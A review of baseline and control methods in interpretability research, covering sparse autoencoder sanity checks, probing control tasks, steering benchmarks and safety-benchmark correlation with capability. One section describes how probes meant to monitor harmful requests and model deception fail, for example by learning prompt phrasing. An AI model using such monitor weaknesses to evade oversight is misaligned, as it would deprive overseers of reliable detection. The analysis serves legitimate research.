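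However, a direction can carry information about a concept without fully aligning with it. A trained direction that has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction r can be any vector of the form 0.8r + 0.6u, where u is a unit vector perpendicular to r. If u points along a concept, the trained direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that concept. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training can produce a similarity nearly thirty times larger than would be expected by chance.

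The team also tried stricter limits. At a limit of 0.95, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. Even this limit allows a similarity of about 0.3 with a chosen concept, and the encoder learns freely throughout. The Soft-Frozen Decoder therefore shows that an SAE can score well with directions far from the model's own, but not that an SAE can score well without learning.

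### A test with known features

The true features of real language models are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features, and built each example by adding about 20 of them with varying strengths. The SAEs matched the data, with 3,200 features and about 20 active at a time. A true feature counted as recovered if some SAE feature had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

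When all the directions were equally common, two popular types of SAE, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions. The team then made some directions much more common than others, as in real text. Explained variance rose to 71%, while BatchTopK recovered 297 directions (9%) and JumpReLU recovered 225 (7%). Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common.

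TopK was the exception among the four SAE types tested, recovering 99.9% of the directions when they were equally common and 43% when they were not. Its success shows that the other SAEs did not fail for lack of information in the data. TopK and BatchTopK differ only in whether they keep the strongest features for each example or across a whole batch, yet BatchTopK recovered almost none of the directions when they were equally common.

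The artificial features occurred independently, whereas real concepts often occur together. On SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features, TopK again did best. When each SAE used 20 features at a time, the average similarity between a true direction and the nearest SAE feature was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the other types. Every type explained at least 77% of the variance.

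On Gemma's activations, restricted versions of TopK were about as competitive as those of the other types. Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK's advantage is an artifact of the artificial data. But this inference relies on the measures that they argue cannot show whether an SAE has found the true features. TopK might have recovered more of Gemma's features than the other SAEs without scoring any differently.

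The same reasoning limits the study's case against SAEs. If a measure barely distinguishes a trained SAE from a partly random one, a high score on it cannot show whether the features are real or spurious. An early version of the abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* said that SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The ICML version says only that current metrics are insufficient to certify meaningful features, and it specifies that three of the four SAE types did badly on the artificial data. This narrower claim fits the evidence better. Whether SAEs are useful is a separate question, which other researchers have studied by comparing them with simple probes.

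### The cost and the delay

Korznikov and colleagues trained each SAE in about 12 hours on one A100 graphics processor (GPU). They recommend training all three restricted versions alongside any new type of SAE, repeating the training with different random starting points where possible, and reporting the gap on each measure instead of a single pass or fail. Training the new SAE and the three restricted versions three times each would mean twelve SAEs and about 144 GPU-hours.

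Randomizing the language model also had a precedent. Adebayo and colleagues published the check for saliency maps in 2018, and Heap and colleagues cite it as the basis for theirs. SAEs became a popular tool for language models only around 2023, and Anthropic's researchers ran the check in their first paper on them. Heap and colleagues note that the automated scores in that paper clearly separated the trained model from the random one. A 2024 study of chess-playing models also found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

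But Anthropic's model had only one layer. By the end of 2024, researchers had trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemma 2, and the first systematic comparison across model sizes appeared in early 2025. In that comparison, the gap was smallest in the largest models, where the early result was the least reliable guide. The check had existed for seven years, but the important delay for SAEs was the two years in which nobody repeated it on larger models.

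The frozen SAEs required more design work than the random language models, because researchers had to decide which parts of an SAE to randomize and what each choice would test. The resulting designs do not automatically carry over to related methods such as transcoders, which imitate what a layer does to its input instead of reconstructing one set of activations. Korznikov and colleagues say that designing suitable random baselines for transcoders is still an open problem.

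## Giving probes a control task

Probes raise a problem that saliency maps and SAEs do not, because a probe learns from labels. Suppose a probe reads a language model's activations and correctly identifies 97% of the words in a newspaper as nouns, verbs and so on. The model may have computed each word's part of speech, or its activations may only record which word it was reading, while the probe learned from the labels that "the" is a determiner and "company" is a noun. In the second case, the accuracy mostly reflects parts of speech that the probe memorized during training.

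### Probes on untrained networks

Two studies in 2018 found that probes do surprisingly well even on untrained networks. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, probed LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. The probe labeled 97.0% of words with the right part of speech on the best trained network and 93.8% on an untrained one. Giving every word its most common label, without using a network, gets 89.9% right.

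The gap widened when Zhang and Bowman trained the probes on only 1% of the labeled sentences. Accuracy fell to 94.8% on the best trained network and to 74.5% on the untrained network, which is worse than always guessing each word's most common label. They suspected that a probe with plenty of labels memorizes combinations of neighboring words and their labels. To test this, they trained probes to identify the neighboring words from the activations, and the probes did better on the untrained network than on any trained one. So the trained networks' advantage on parts of speech did not come from preserving the words better.

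In *What you can cram into a single vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) ran ten probing tasks on activations that represent whole sentences. They compared an LSTM trained to translate English into French with one whose weights above the word embeddings were random. Probes identified the tense of the main verb 89.5% of the time on the trained network and 89.2% on the random one. On both networks, they scored about 73% at detecting sentences in which the researchers had replaced a word with an unsuitable one. An average of the word embeddings scored only 54% on that task, where guessing gives 50%, so the random layers helped. Conneau and colleagues attributed this to the network's architecture. Training did improve results on other tasks, such as identifying a sentence's main grammatical parts (81.9% against 71.8%).

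Testing a probe on a random network shows how much of the probe's accuracy is possible without training the network, but not how much comes from the probe itself.

### Labels that a probe can only memorize

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured the probe's contribution by giving the probe labels unrelated to language. They randomly assigned each distinct word one of the 45 part-of-speech labels, with common labels more likely, and kept that label every time the word occurred. For example, "dog" might always be labeled an adverb and "quickly" a determiner.

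They trained the same kind of probe on the same activations with these arbitrary labels. The probe can succeed only by recognizing each word and remembering its label, and it has to guess for words that did not appear in training. Each word has to keep the same label throughout, because if every occurrence got a new random label, no probe could predict the labels in new text, however good it was at memorizing.

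Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang calculated it for linear and multilayer probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs. A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the activations for each label and picks the label with the highest sum. A multilayer probe first passes the activations through one or more layers of its own units, so it can learn more complicated rules.

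| Probe | Real labels (%) | Control labels (%) | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the 1,000-unit probe have nearly the same accuracy, labeling 97.2% and 97.3% of words correctly. With arbitrary labels, the linear probe gets 71.2% right and the 1,000-unit probe gets 92.8%. The larger probe could therefore have reached nearly all of its original accuracy by memorizing a label for each word, while the linear probe could not.

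This doesn't prove that the larger probe looked up words. As Barez and colleagues put it, low selectivity means that we cannot tell. Selectivity also doesn't measure the share of the accuracy that comes from the network, because the two tasks differ in difficulty. For example, "love" has the same control label in every sentence, while its real label depends on the sentence.

In the table's last row, a much smaller hidden layer raises selectivity and barely lowers accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain probes, randomly switches off parts of the probe during training. It left the selectivity of the 1,000-unit probe at about 4. On the harder task of finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, that probe scored 92.3% with real labels and 93.0% with arbitrary ones. A simpler probe was more selective but reached only 89.0%. Hewitt and Liang accept that a researcher may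 need the more flexible probe for this task, because a simple probe may be unable to extract some information about sentence structure.

The control task also changed the comparison between layers. Earlier studies had found part-of-speech probes more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second. Hewitt and Liang found the same, but the second layer's selectivity was higher. They also tested an untrained LSTM on top of ELMo's word embeddings:

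| Activations | Accuracy, linear (%) | Selectivity, linear | Accuracy, 1,000 units (%) | Selectivity, 1,000 units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

With the 1,000-unit probe, the untrained network slightly beats ELMo's second layer. But the control scores show that words are harder to identify from that layer, so a probe there has to get more of its accuracy from something other than word identity. Someone who ran only the random-network check could miss this and conclude that the second layer had learned nothing about parts of speech.

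The same table shows that accuracy on arbitrary labels depends on the activations as well as on the probe, which is a weakness of the method. The linear probe's accuracy on these labels was about 76% on the untrained network and 65% on ELMo's second layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered the same problem with a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe scored 74.48% on arbitrary labels, which made it the least selective of the probes compared, although another test had ranked it as the most selective. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on a control task.

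### Whether memorizing is a fault

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the choice between a network that represents grammar and a probe that learns it. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between the labels T and the activations R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about a word's label, in bits, before seeing the activations, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. A probe's average prediction error, measured as cross-entropy, can't be lower than H(T | R), so subtracting that error from H(T) gives a lower bound on the information the activations carry about the label. A better probe gives a tighter bound. For English, the uncertainty was 3.61 bits and the best probe on BERT reduced it to 0.23, so the activations carry at least 3.38 bits. On this view, researchers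 should always use the most accurate probe they can train, even if its selectivity is low.

Pimentel and colleagues also object that the control task removes the ambiguity that makes real language hard, and that its ideal solution is a lookup table. Maximizing selectivity means choosing a probe that is bad at memorizing, although people memorize a great deal when they learn a language. Hewitt and Liang had noticed that the multilayer probe often labeled names such as the "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plurals, perhaps because it combined cues that the model kept separate. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the more accurate probe makes fewer errors overall, so it is less likely to mislead.

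Pimentel and colleagues prove that, under their definition, a network's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the text does if every sentence gets different activations, because one could in principle recover the sentence from them. BERT almost certainly meets this condition, but a random network can meet it too, so the amount of information cannot show what training added. They conclude that researchers need a rigorous measure of how easy the information is to extract, which is close to what Hewitt and Liang were trying to measure.

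They still compared BERT with a baseline, word embeddings that ignore the rest of the sentence. BERT's activations gave more information about parts of speech than these embeddings in only five of eleven languages, and never by more than 9%. In most of the others the estimated gain was negative, which is impossible in theory and shows how rough the estimates are. For the grammatical relation between two words, BERT did better in every language, but by 12% at most. Part-of-speech labeling is therefore a poor test of whether a model uses context, whichever probe a researcher chooses.

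Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure of how easy the information is to extract. In their setup, Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. A label with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and a blind guess among 45 labels takes about 5.5.

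Bob doesn't have a trained probe at the start, so Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels at the full price. Both of them train the same probe on those labels and use it to encode the next batch. They then retrain it on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. If the activations have a clear pattern, the probe finds it after a few examples and the remaining labels are cheap. If the probe has to memorize words one at a time, it keeps paying for words it has not seen. (A second version of the measure counts the bits needed to describe the probe itself, and gave similar results.)

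| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels (%) | Accuracy, control labels (%) | Code length, real (thousand bits) | Code length, control (thousand bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word embeddings | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the first layer, the accuracies differ by less than 6 points, but the arbitrary labels take more than five times as many bits. On the embeddings, the probe is more accurate with the arbitrary labels, probably because an embedding without context is the same for the noun "love" and the verb. The code is still shorter for the real labels. Voita and Titov tried 10 probe designs on the embeddings, and accuracy was higher with the arbitrary labels in 8 of them, but the code for those labels was never shorter.

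The measure also separates trained networks from random ones, though less sharply. In a related experiment, probes scored 97.8% on part-of-speech tagging with ELMo's first layer and 95.7% with a version that had random layers above the embeddings. The code for the random version was about 50% longer. Voita and Titov point out that cutting the training data, as Zhang and Bowman did, and shrinking the probe, as Hewitt and Liang did, were indirect ways of measuring the same effort. *Pareto Probing* (2020) similarly argues for weighing a probe's accuracy against its complexity, since a researcher can easily game either one alone.

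### Information that the network does not use

Even high selectivity does not show that the network uses the information.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using about 70,000 sentence pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense. Tense could not help with this task because it never varied. They trained comparison networks on the same number of ordinary pairs. For one type of network, probes predicted tense with 82.8% accuracy after past-tense training and 82.9% after ordinary training.

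A control task would not have revealed this. The probes could not have memorized the verbs, because the test sentences used different ones, so they were reading tense from the activations. Much of the information came from the pretrained word embeddings. When Ravichander and colleagues started the same type of network from random embeddings, probe accuracy fell from about 82% to 61%, still above the 50% expected from guessing. In artificial data, networks even encoded a property that varied at random.

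To find out whether a network uses a property, researchers can remove it and see what changes. Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, and found that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether the model needs the information to predict words. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) lays out the procedure:

1. Train a probe to confirm that the property is present.
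2. Remove the property from the activations and measure how much worse the model predicts words.
3. Remove the same amount of random information, and check that this does less damage.
4. Put the property back explicitly, and check that performance recovers.

The third step serves as the control task, since deleting almost anything from a network's activations may do some harm. The result also depends on how much is removed. Removing too much damages unrelated information, while removing too little may make a necessary property look unnecessary. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that the common practice of deleting one direction can remove too little. Its probes passed the control test easily. On the task of tracking whether a count is odd or even, they were almost perfectly accurate with real labels and 50% accurate with shuffled ones. This did not show whether the networks needed the information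 the probes had read.

### Probes for harmful requests and deception

Developers now want to use probes as monitors that warn when a user makes a harmful request or a model is being deceptive. These probes label whole prompts or answers instead of single words, which changes what a control task can detect.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets, but their accuracy often fell sharply on other datasets. One probe on Llama-3.1-70B fell from 99.4% to 0.5% on a standard collection of harmful requests, missing nearly all of them. A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases also usually scored above 95% on the original datasets.

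Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt but keep its grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o also rephrased the prompts, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had largely learned how the harmful prompts were phrased. They had also learned alarming words, and flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process.

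Giving each prompt a random label would probably not have exposed any of this. A probe cannot predict random labels for prompts it has never seen, so it would have scored about 50% on them, and its selectivity would have looked excellent. Hewitt and Liang's control works because a probe can do well on it by recognizing words, which is the shortcut they suspected. The suspected shortcut for these probes was phrasing, which the rewritten prompts tested directly. The results do not show that the models fail to represent harmfulness, since a probe trained on better-matched prompts might find it.

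*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows how to adapt a control task to a new shortcut. Its probes predict whether activations copied from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control gives all the activations at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so a probe that used only position would do no better than the control. All 50 probes beat the second control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

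Later work found that probes for harmful requests do better than keyword matching but fall short of real understanding. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes clearly beat a word-based classifier on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. Much of that advantage disappeared on an independent set of prompts, where the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) tried to prevent such shortcuts by restricting probes to a few directions that separate harmful from harmless personas. Across 10 datasets, these probes generalized better than probes trained on the full activations.

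The word "control" can be confusing in work on deception probes. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced a published deception probe using 1,000 "control samples", but these are ordinary requests that set the threshold for false alarms and do not test what the probe could have memorized. Probes that learn without labels cannot have a control task that tests memorization, so researchers had to devise a different test for them.

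A monitor can be useful even if it reads information that the model ignores, as long as it stays accurate on new inputs. Whether the model uses the information matters more for explaining a deceptive answer or preventing one by changing the activations. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B while the model was instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked SAE features once by how closely they matched the probe's direction and once by how strongly they affected the model's answer. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

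Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many the team removed. Removing features that only the probe relied on changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. When the team ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the contrast shrank to 12% against 8.5%. Almost all the changes were from "true" to "false", whether or not "false" was correct, so removing the features did not make the model more honest.

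## Comparing a method with the simplest alternative

A word-counting classifier detected harmful prompts nearly as well as Wang and colleagues' probes, without using the language model's activations. If a new method does no better than a simple baseline like this, people have little reason to use it, even if it has found something real.

### Choosing a fair baseline

A fair baseline gets the same data, tuning and access to the model as the new method. Otherwise the new method may perform better only because it had more of these.

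Tuning a new method more than its baseline makes the new method look better even when the two are equally good. Suppose a researcher tries ten versions of a new method, all with a true accuracy of 80%, and chance typically shifts each measured accuracy by 2 points. The best of the ten will score about 83% on average, while an equally good baseline, run once, will score about 80%. To avoid this, the researcher should also try ten versions of the baseline, pick the best version of each method on validation data, and report accuracy on separate test data.

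In a fair comparison, the baseline can use any information that people will have when they use the method. People who can run a probe on a model's activations usually also have the text that produced them, so the baseline is allowed to read that text.

A comparison can be unfair even when the method and its baseline are treated identically. In 2024, Anthropic researchers reported that probes on SAE features slightly outperformed ordinary probes on raw activations. For both kinds of probe, they summarized each text by the maximum value that each feature or activation reached in it. An SAE feature's maximum indicates whether a concept came up anywhere in the text. A single raw activation rarely corresponds to one concept, so its maximum is much less informative. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that ordinary probes work poorly on such summaries.

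They also measured how much the choice of baseline mattered. SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets when both kinds of probe used only a text's last token. They won on 19.6% when they used the whole text and the baseline still used only the last token. When the baseline also used the whole text, through a learned weighting of the tokens, the SAE probes won on 8.7%.

### SAE probes in difficult conditions

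Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAEs on probing because SAEs might help with it. If SAE features match concepts, a probe should need only a few of them, so it should work better when data is scarce or faulty.

The team collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Most of the experiments used Gemma-2-9B. To build the SAE probe, they took the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the class from a weighted sum of those features. The baselines were five kinds of classifier on the raw activations, including logistic regression. The team tried ten settings for each.

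Some SAE probes will beat the baselines on some datasets by luck, so the team imagined a practitioner who tries every method on a dataset, keeps whichever does best on validation data, and applies it to test data. They compared the practitioner's test scores with and without SAE probes among the options, and called this the "quiver of arrows" approach. An SAE probe that got lucky on the validation data would lower the practitioner's test score.

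With plenty of balanced data, where the team had expected little benefit from SAE probes, the practitioner picked one on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly. The team then cut the training data to as few as two examples, or made one class as rare as 5%. In these settings the practitioner picked SAE probes on up to 40 datasets, but the average score still did not improve.

In two other conditions the validation data would have been misleading, so the team compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe was no better when they flipped some of the training labels, and it was often worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. For example, one feature scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but only 0.64 after the team translated the test sentences into French. The feature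 did not respond to the French phrase at all.

These results count against using SAEs for probing. They are weaker evidence that SAE features aren't real, because even a dictionary of the model's true features might give probes only a small advantage, as Kantamneni and colleagues point out.

### SAEs, prompts and finetuning

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods for detecting a concept in a text and for steering a model to include the concept in its answers. They used two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from published descriptions of SAE features.

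Every method that learns from labels got 144 examples per concept, half of which contained the concept. The detection test also included difficult cases in which a related word appeared in a different sense. In the steering test, the model answered ordinary instructions while each method pushed it toward the concept. A language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was.

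The overall steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c). Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the score 0, so a model can't score well just by repeating the concept's name. For each concept, a method's steering strength could be chosen from 14 values. Half the instructions were used to choose it and the other half to compute the score.

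| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Finetuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| One direction trained for both jobs (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE, feature matched by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
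| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

The first SAE row is an unfair comparison for detection because only the other methods had labeled examples. Using the same examples to choose the SAE's feature raised its score from 0.695 to 0.917, about the same as counting words. The data may have helped word counting somewhat, since GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts containing each concept and Gemma wrote most of the others, so a classifier could partly succeed by recognizing which model wrote a text. Every method that learned from the labels could have used the same shortcut.

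Labeled examples did not improve the SAE's steering. The linear probe ranked near the top for detection but near the bottom for steering, so a direction that detects a concept may be useless for producing it. Difference in means, the simplest way to build a steering direction, beat the SAE at both detection and steering. On the larger model, prompting scored about 1.07 for steering, while the SAE scored below 0.2.

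Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) object in *Steering LLMs?* that prompting can seem an unfair baseline because developers trained these models to follow instructions. Whether it is unfair depends on the claim being tested. Someone who wants a poem about baseball can ask for one, so a steering method meant for that purpose has to work better than a prompt. If the claim is only that a certain feature represents baseball, the fact that prompting works better than steering is little evidence against it.

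### Attempts to reverse the steering result

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that Wu and colleagues steered with the wrong features. Some features mainly respond to words in the input, others mainly affect which words the model writes, and few do both. Arad and colleagues looked for the second kind by strengthening a feature while the model continued the phrase "In my experience," and checking whether words associated with that feature became more likely.

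Arad and colleagues kept only features that scored well on this check. The SAE's average steering score on Gemma-2-9B rose to 0.546 on one layer and 0.470 on the other, compared with the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues had reported. However, Arad and colleagues got 0.293 and 0.387 in their own run without the filter. Selecting features therefore multiplied the score by about 1.9 on one layer and 1.2 on the other, less than the two- to threefold improvement in their abstract.

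The filter also removed the concepts that belonged to the rejected features. The SAE's new average therefore covers only concepts with a promising feature, while the scores for prompting and finetuning cover all the concepts. A fair comparison would score every method on the remaining concepts, or count the removed concepts as failures for the SAE. Even without this correction, prompting scored about twice as high as the SAE.

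Jørgensen and Hansen gave SAE features better labels by matching them to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, and kept the 50 best matches from each forum. On several forums, steering with these features came close to the AxBench score for LoRA, but that score came from Wu and colleagues, who had measured it on different concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts than on the old ones, which suggests that the new ones were easier and that LoRA might have scored higher on them too. Steering with SAE features still did worse than prompting, and Jørgensen and Hansen call it a form of "controlled damage" that makes a model less useful in production.

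Poor descriptions probably do explain part of the original result, since SAE steering with the new labels came much closer to prompting on the rating for including the concept. Wu and colleagues had suspected this because the automatic descriptions they used tend to be about single words and miss more abstract concepts.

Activation steering in general may not be so far behind prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found that a prompt changes a model's activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas the usual steering methods add the same amount at every token. They trained a steering method to imitate the uneven pattern and report that it compares favorably with prompting on AxBench. Their method learns from successful prompts, so it can't replace prompting where no good prompt exists.

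*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticizes AxBench because its concepts come from SAE features, which are often very specific, and its instructions were not designed to test those concepts. According to *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), steering benchmarks do not test whether a method stays reliable at one fixed setting. This omission probably favored steering in AxBench, because Wu and colleagues chose a new steering strength for every concept, while prompting had no strength to adjust.

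### Using SAEs to find unknown concepts

After these studies, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) reply in *Position* that the tests measured the wrong thing. In both probing and steering, the researcher names a concept and then acts on it, which other methods do well. An SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, so a probe on its features has less information than a probe on the original activations. They argue that the strength of SAEs is listing candidate concepts when nobody knows which one to look for.

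Their main example is a method by Movva and colleagues for generating hypotheses about questions such as what makes people click on headlines. The method trains an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, picks the features that best predict clicks, and has a language model describe them. Its hypotheses were statistically significant more often than those from prompting a language model, topic models or short phrases, and human raters found them more helpful. Another example comes from an Anthropic study of a model writing a rhyming couplet. Features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before the model began the second line, which ended in "rabbit". This suggested that the model had planned its rhyme, and experiments that changed the activations supported this.

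Peng and colleagues add that SAE features can be useful for discovery even when they are unreliable. Once a researcher has used an SAE to form the hypothesis that headlines about protests get more clicks, they can label headlines directly and test the hypothesis without the SAE. The test needs fresh headlines because some features will predict clicks in the original data by chance.

The distinction fits the published results, but Peng and colleagues drew it after seeing those results. The main study does compare its method with simple baselines, though Movva led that study and also co-wrote the defense. The rhyming study's evidence comes from intervening on the model, which does not show that a simpler method would have missed the plan.

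Kantamneni and colleagues had already tried using SAEs to find faults in datasets, a task close to discovery. One SAE feature appeared to detect ungrammatical sentences, and its output conflicted with many labels in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not. Many of the sentences labeled grammatical were ungrammatical. In another dataset, a feature that responded to punctuation led the team to notice that AI-written texts more often ended in a period and human ones in a space. Logistic regression on the raw activations also pointed to both faults.

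This weakens the case for SAEs, but the comparison was not entirely fair to them. The team found the faults with SAE features first, so they already knew what to look for when they tried the baseline. A better test would give each method to people who don't know the faults and count how many they find. It could also include the partly random SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues used.

The SAE feature did better than the baseline, logistic regression, on one measure. The team had three language models vote on which sentences were grammatical, and the vote disagreed with a quarter of CoLA's labels. On those sentences, the single feature agreed with the vote much more often than logistic regression did. But the two were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the feature must have done worse on the correctly labeled ones. Logistic regression had learned from the faulty labels and tended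 to repeat them. Even random guessing could beat such a classifier on the mislabeled sentences alone.

### Descriptions of a model's activations

Some newer methods produce explanations in ordinary language. A researcher copies activations from the model under study (the target) into a second language model (the verbalizer) and asks the verbalizer a question about them. A simple baseline is to give the verbalizer the target's input text instead of the activations.

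In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) compared this baseline with Patchscopes, which inserts activations into an unmodified verbalizer, and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), which first trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations. The test came from earlier work on these methods and covered six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport.

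| Target and verbalizer | LIT (%) | Patchscopes (%) | Text only (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64 | 38 | 64 |
| Ministral-8B | 61 | 27 | 68 |

Patchscopes did badly even though it produced a separate answer for each layer of the verbalizer and the researchers counted a question as correct if any of those answers was right.

Since the baseline never saw the target's activations, success on this test can't show that a verbalizer reveals knowledge stored in the target. The activations might serve only as a copy of the text. To test whether this was possible, Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the text from the activations, then gave only the reconstruction to an ordinary copy of Llama. That copy averaged 64% on the same six kinds of fact, the same as LIT.

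They then built a test that the text-only baseline could not pass. They trained the target on biographies of invented people with invented nationalities, foods and sports, and confirmed that it had learned them. The verbalizer had never seen these people. LIT and Patchscopes scored 0% on all six attributes. In a milder version, the researchers gave the people realistic names but shuffled their attributes. The verbalizer's answers matched the original attributes, which went with the names, better than the shuffled ones the target had learned.

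When the verbalizer had also studied a set of invented people, LIT answered 24% of questions correctly on average. It answered 27% correctly when only the verbalizer knew them and the target did not, so the target's knowledge made no visible difference. (Each attribute had at most ten possible values in this test, so guessing would explain part of both scores.)

A linear probe trained on the target's activations averaged only about 25%, so the verbalizers may have done poorly partly because the activations did not contain the facts in an easily readable form. The experiments also used only models with about 8 billion parameters. They do not rule out that a verbalizer could report information stored in a target, but they show that the earlier test could not have established whether it did.

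### General capability as a baseline for safety benchmarks

A model may do well on a safety benchmark just by being more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely safety scores follow general capability. When scores follow capability closely, a developer can raise them by training a larger model and present the result as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing.

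The team collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They rescaled the scores on each benchmark to have mean 0 and variance 1, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varied most between models. This sum, the capability score, accounted for about 71% of the variation between models.

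They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the capability scores and each safety benchmark, which was scored so that higher always meant safer. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at about 68% on average. They treated a correlation below 40% as low.

| Benchmark | Intended to measure | Correlation with capability (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | Overseeing models on long texts | 89 |
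| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally | 33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests under attack | −31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text games | −50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −88 |

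About half of the benchmarks correlated closely with capability. Training compute, which the team estimated for many models as 6 × parameters × training tokens, gave similar correlations. The negative correlations mean that more capable models did worse. Capability predicts the biosecurity score as well as it predicts the QuALITY score, but making a model more capable doesn't improve its biosecurity score.

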